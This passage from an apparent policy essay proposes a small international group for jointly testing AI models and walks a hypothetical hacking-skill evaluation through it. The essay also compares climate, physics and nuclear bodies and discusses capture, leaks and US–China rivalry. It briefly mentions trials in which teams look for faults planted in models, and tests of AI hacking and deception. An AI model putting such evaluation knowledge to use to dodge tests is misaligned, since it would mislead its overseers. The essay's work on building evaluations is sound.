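Few of the proposals settle who chooses the thresholds, which is probably the hardest question. Finke examines it for an agreement that limits training compute. He recommends limiting compute for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would decide what conditions developers must meet before the limits are relaxed.

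Finke considers a council of experts that would judge whether the danger had fallen far enough. He thinks a government might reject the council's judgment because it has different priorities, such as caring more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI, or because it is more or less cautious than the experts. He also considers giving the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of technical problems.

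Separating measurement from policy would avoid much of this conflict. An international laboratory could report that a model solved 40 percent of an agreed set of hacking tasks, and the United States, China and the European Union could each decide how to respond. They would still argue about which tasks belong in the set, but they could no longer reject an inconvenient score merely because it came from a rival's test.

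### Climate panels, colliders and inspectors

People who propose new AI bodies often compare them to three older ones. Each comparison suits a different job and can be misleading when applied to another.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summarises published research but does none of its own. Governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it difficult for them to disown it later but also lets them bargain over the wording. The UN's AI panel also summarises existing research, but without line-by-line approval. This model suits subjects with plenty of published research, but it would do little to help develop a test of deception that nobody has designed yet.

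CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a suitable model for funding research and sharing expensive equipment. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, and its founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. A "CERN for AI safety" could support scientists who cannot afford to study large models. But a shared data centre could be misused in ways that a particle collider cannot, and a duty to publish would conflict with keeping hacking tasks secret.

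The International Atomic Energy Agency is a suitable model for inspection. Finke notes that states gave it an unprecedented degree of control because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable risk. Its inspectors also work with clear quantities, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, which the agency treats as roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb. Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, but they could not measure a model's capacity for harm that way.

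The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. An AI inspectorate that relied on the Council for enforcement could expose cheating by either country, but that country could veto any punishment. Countries can also leave, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though Finke notes that the UN does not recognise this as legitimate.

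A less famous precedent is a better model for writing and running tests. In 1999, national measurement institutes, including those of the United States and China, agreed to recognise one another's calibration certificates. Their laboratories regularly measure the same object and publish how far their results differ. They don't have to trust one another's intentions, because anyone can see when a laboratory that measures badly disagrees with the rest. For AI, laboratories could all test the same open-weight model.

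### A small group before any treaty

Governments could create a small joint testing group without first agreeing on limits for AI. The Group of Scientific Experts similarly worked on monitoring long before the nuclear test ban. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for AI arms control but recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. A joint testing group would be one such measure.

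The group might have 25 specialists from American, Chinese, European and Singaporean laboratories. Singapore could host the meetings and employ a few staff. Each laboratory could run tests on its own computers, which would largely avoid the problem of shipping controlled chips. In its first two years the group could attempt three things: a test of hacking skill based on published flaws, a trial in which each team looks for faults that another has planted in a model, and a check that a chip is running the declared model.

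Employing 25 specialists at $300,000 a year each, including travel and overheads, would cost $7.5 million. Renting 64 advanced chips all year at $3 an hour each would add about $1.7 million. The total, roughly $9 million, is about three-fifths of the annual budget of CAISI, the American testing body. These prices are only illustrative, but lack of money is probably not the main obstacle.

Choosing the members would be harder. If universities chose them, officials could dismiss the results as academic. If governments chose them, they might send people with instructions to delay. Universities could choose the scientists while each government sent an observer, who would see the evidence but could not block publication. Chinese members might still need permission to travel, and some American laboratories would probably stay away.

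Singapore's neutrality also has limits. The country depends on American permission for many new chips, and it was not on SESEC's August list of WAICO's 37 members. Beijing might therefore see it as closer to Washington, although Chinese scientists have so far attended meetings there without difficulty. If this became a problem, the group could alternate its meetings between Singapore and Geneva.

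### Following one test through the group

Suppose the group wants to measure how well an AI agent can break into computer systems.

The members first write down that the test measures the share of 200 tasks the agent solves with a fixed set of tools, a fixed text allowance and one attempt per task. They use only flaws that software makers have already repaired, and a simple program scores the results. Companies can comment on the draft but cannot vote.

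Five laboratories then run the test on the same open-weight model. Four of them report that it solved 58, 60, 62 and 64 of the 200 tasks, an average of 30.5 percent. The Beijing laboratory reports 88, or 44 percent. An American newspaper may accuse the other four of missing a danger if the model is Chinese, or the Beijing laboratory of exaggerating one if the model is American.

The group can first check whether chance explains the gap, with the calculation used earlier for two institutes. The combined success rate is 332 in 1,000, or 33.2 percent, so

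*z* = (0.440 − 0.305) / √(0.332 × 0.668 × (1/200 + 1/800)) ≈ 3.6

Chance would produce such a gap in fewer than one trial in 500, even allowing for the group having picked the most unusual of five results. The Beijing test was probably different in some way.

The laboratories exchange their records, and an engineer from Singapore repeats the test with Beijing's settings. She finds that Beijing's agent could reach the internet, where it looked up published solutions. Nobody cheated, but to prevent the same mistake, the group adds a rule to the standard that test computers must have no outside connection. Beijing's repeat run then solves 63 tasks. If the engineer had found no explanation, the group would have published both scores and told regulators not to rely on the test yet.

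The tasks will soon become too easy. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel estimated in its preliminary report that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. ISO and IEC usually wait five years to revise a standard. If the trend continued that long, the length would grow at least 380-fold, and more than 30,000-fold at the faster rate, so any fixed set of tasks would be outdated by then.

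The group should therefore divide the standard in two. The main text would say how to set up, score and report a test, and might last for years. An annex would hold the tasks, which the group would replace whenever the best models solved more than 80 percent of them. To make old and new scores comparable, laboratories would run both sets of tasks on several open-weight models whose weights have not changed. If one of these models scored 70 percent on the old tasks and 35 percent on the new ones, the drop would be due to harder tasks, since the model was the same.

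The last step is regulation, where lawmakers can make a voluntary standard binding by referring to it. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act, and the first from their AI committee was approved by the summer of 2026. The group could send its main text to CEN and CENELEC and to the ISO/IEC committee. Chinese officials could adopt the same text through their own system and choose a different passing score.

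Both sides have already endorsed mutual recognition. The Venice scientists asked states to recognise each other's safety frameworks, and the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai called for mutual recognition of standards. If states did this, a company could test its model once and show the result in both markets, which would give companies a commercial reason to support the test.

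### Capture, delay, leaks and rivals

Governments and companies will try to influence any body whose tests matter. The 2024 paper on AI safety institutes warns that most members of the ISO/IEC committee are general standards organisations without deep knowledge of AI. These organisations depend on advice from people in their own countries, and companies have the most specialists. The paper recommends giving government safety institutes a larger advisory role, which would limit companies' influence but increase governments'.

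Politics can weaken an international body. For example, critics have accused the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that writes technical standards, of accepting weak or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have left it. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues also argued in Tech Policy Press that the UN panel's preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence.

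The best protection is to let outsiders repeat the work. If the group publishes its method and tries it on open-weight models, a biased test will be easier to expose than a biased committee report. This helps less with closed models, because the developer can still decide who gets access. A company could threaten to withdraw access after a bad result, so governments would eventually have to guarantee it by law.

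Small groups can avoid some of the delay of larger ones by leaving people out. A test that 25 specialists write in six months will have less authority than a standard that 39 countries have approved. It makes sense to use the small group for trials and the large committee for the parts that have stopped changing, though the committee would still be too slow to choose individual tasks.

Leaks are a stronger reason for caution. Suppose 50 people have access to a central store of secret hacking tasks, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of leaking them. The chance that the whole set leaks within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. If five laboratories each keep a fifth of the tasks, with ten people having access to each part, the chance of some leak is the same, but the expected loss falls from 39 percent of the tasks to about 10 percent. The laboratories can then replace only the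 part that leaked.

The incident registry in the October letter would need similar care. The signatories want it to become public eventually. It could publish a short notice of each incident immediately and the technical details after engineers have fixed the weakness.

The last danger is that Washington and Beijing each support their own bodies and ignore the other's results. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese-led standards. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO before the November summit in Shenzhen. American officials are unlikely to accept soon, since many see WAICO as a rival to their own Pax Silica initiative.

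A country can join both WAICO and Pax Silica, as Kazakhstan has. Kazakhstan also has the former nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk, where American and Soviet scientists once compared their instruments. A Kazakh laboratory could run an American test and a Chinese test on the same open-weight models and publish the results. If both tests ranked the models in the same order, regulators could work out a rough conversion between the scores. If the rankings differed, scientists would know that the tests were measuring different things and could look for the reason.
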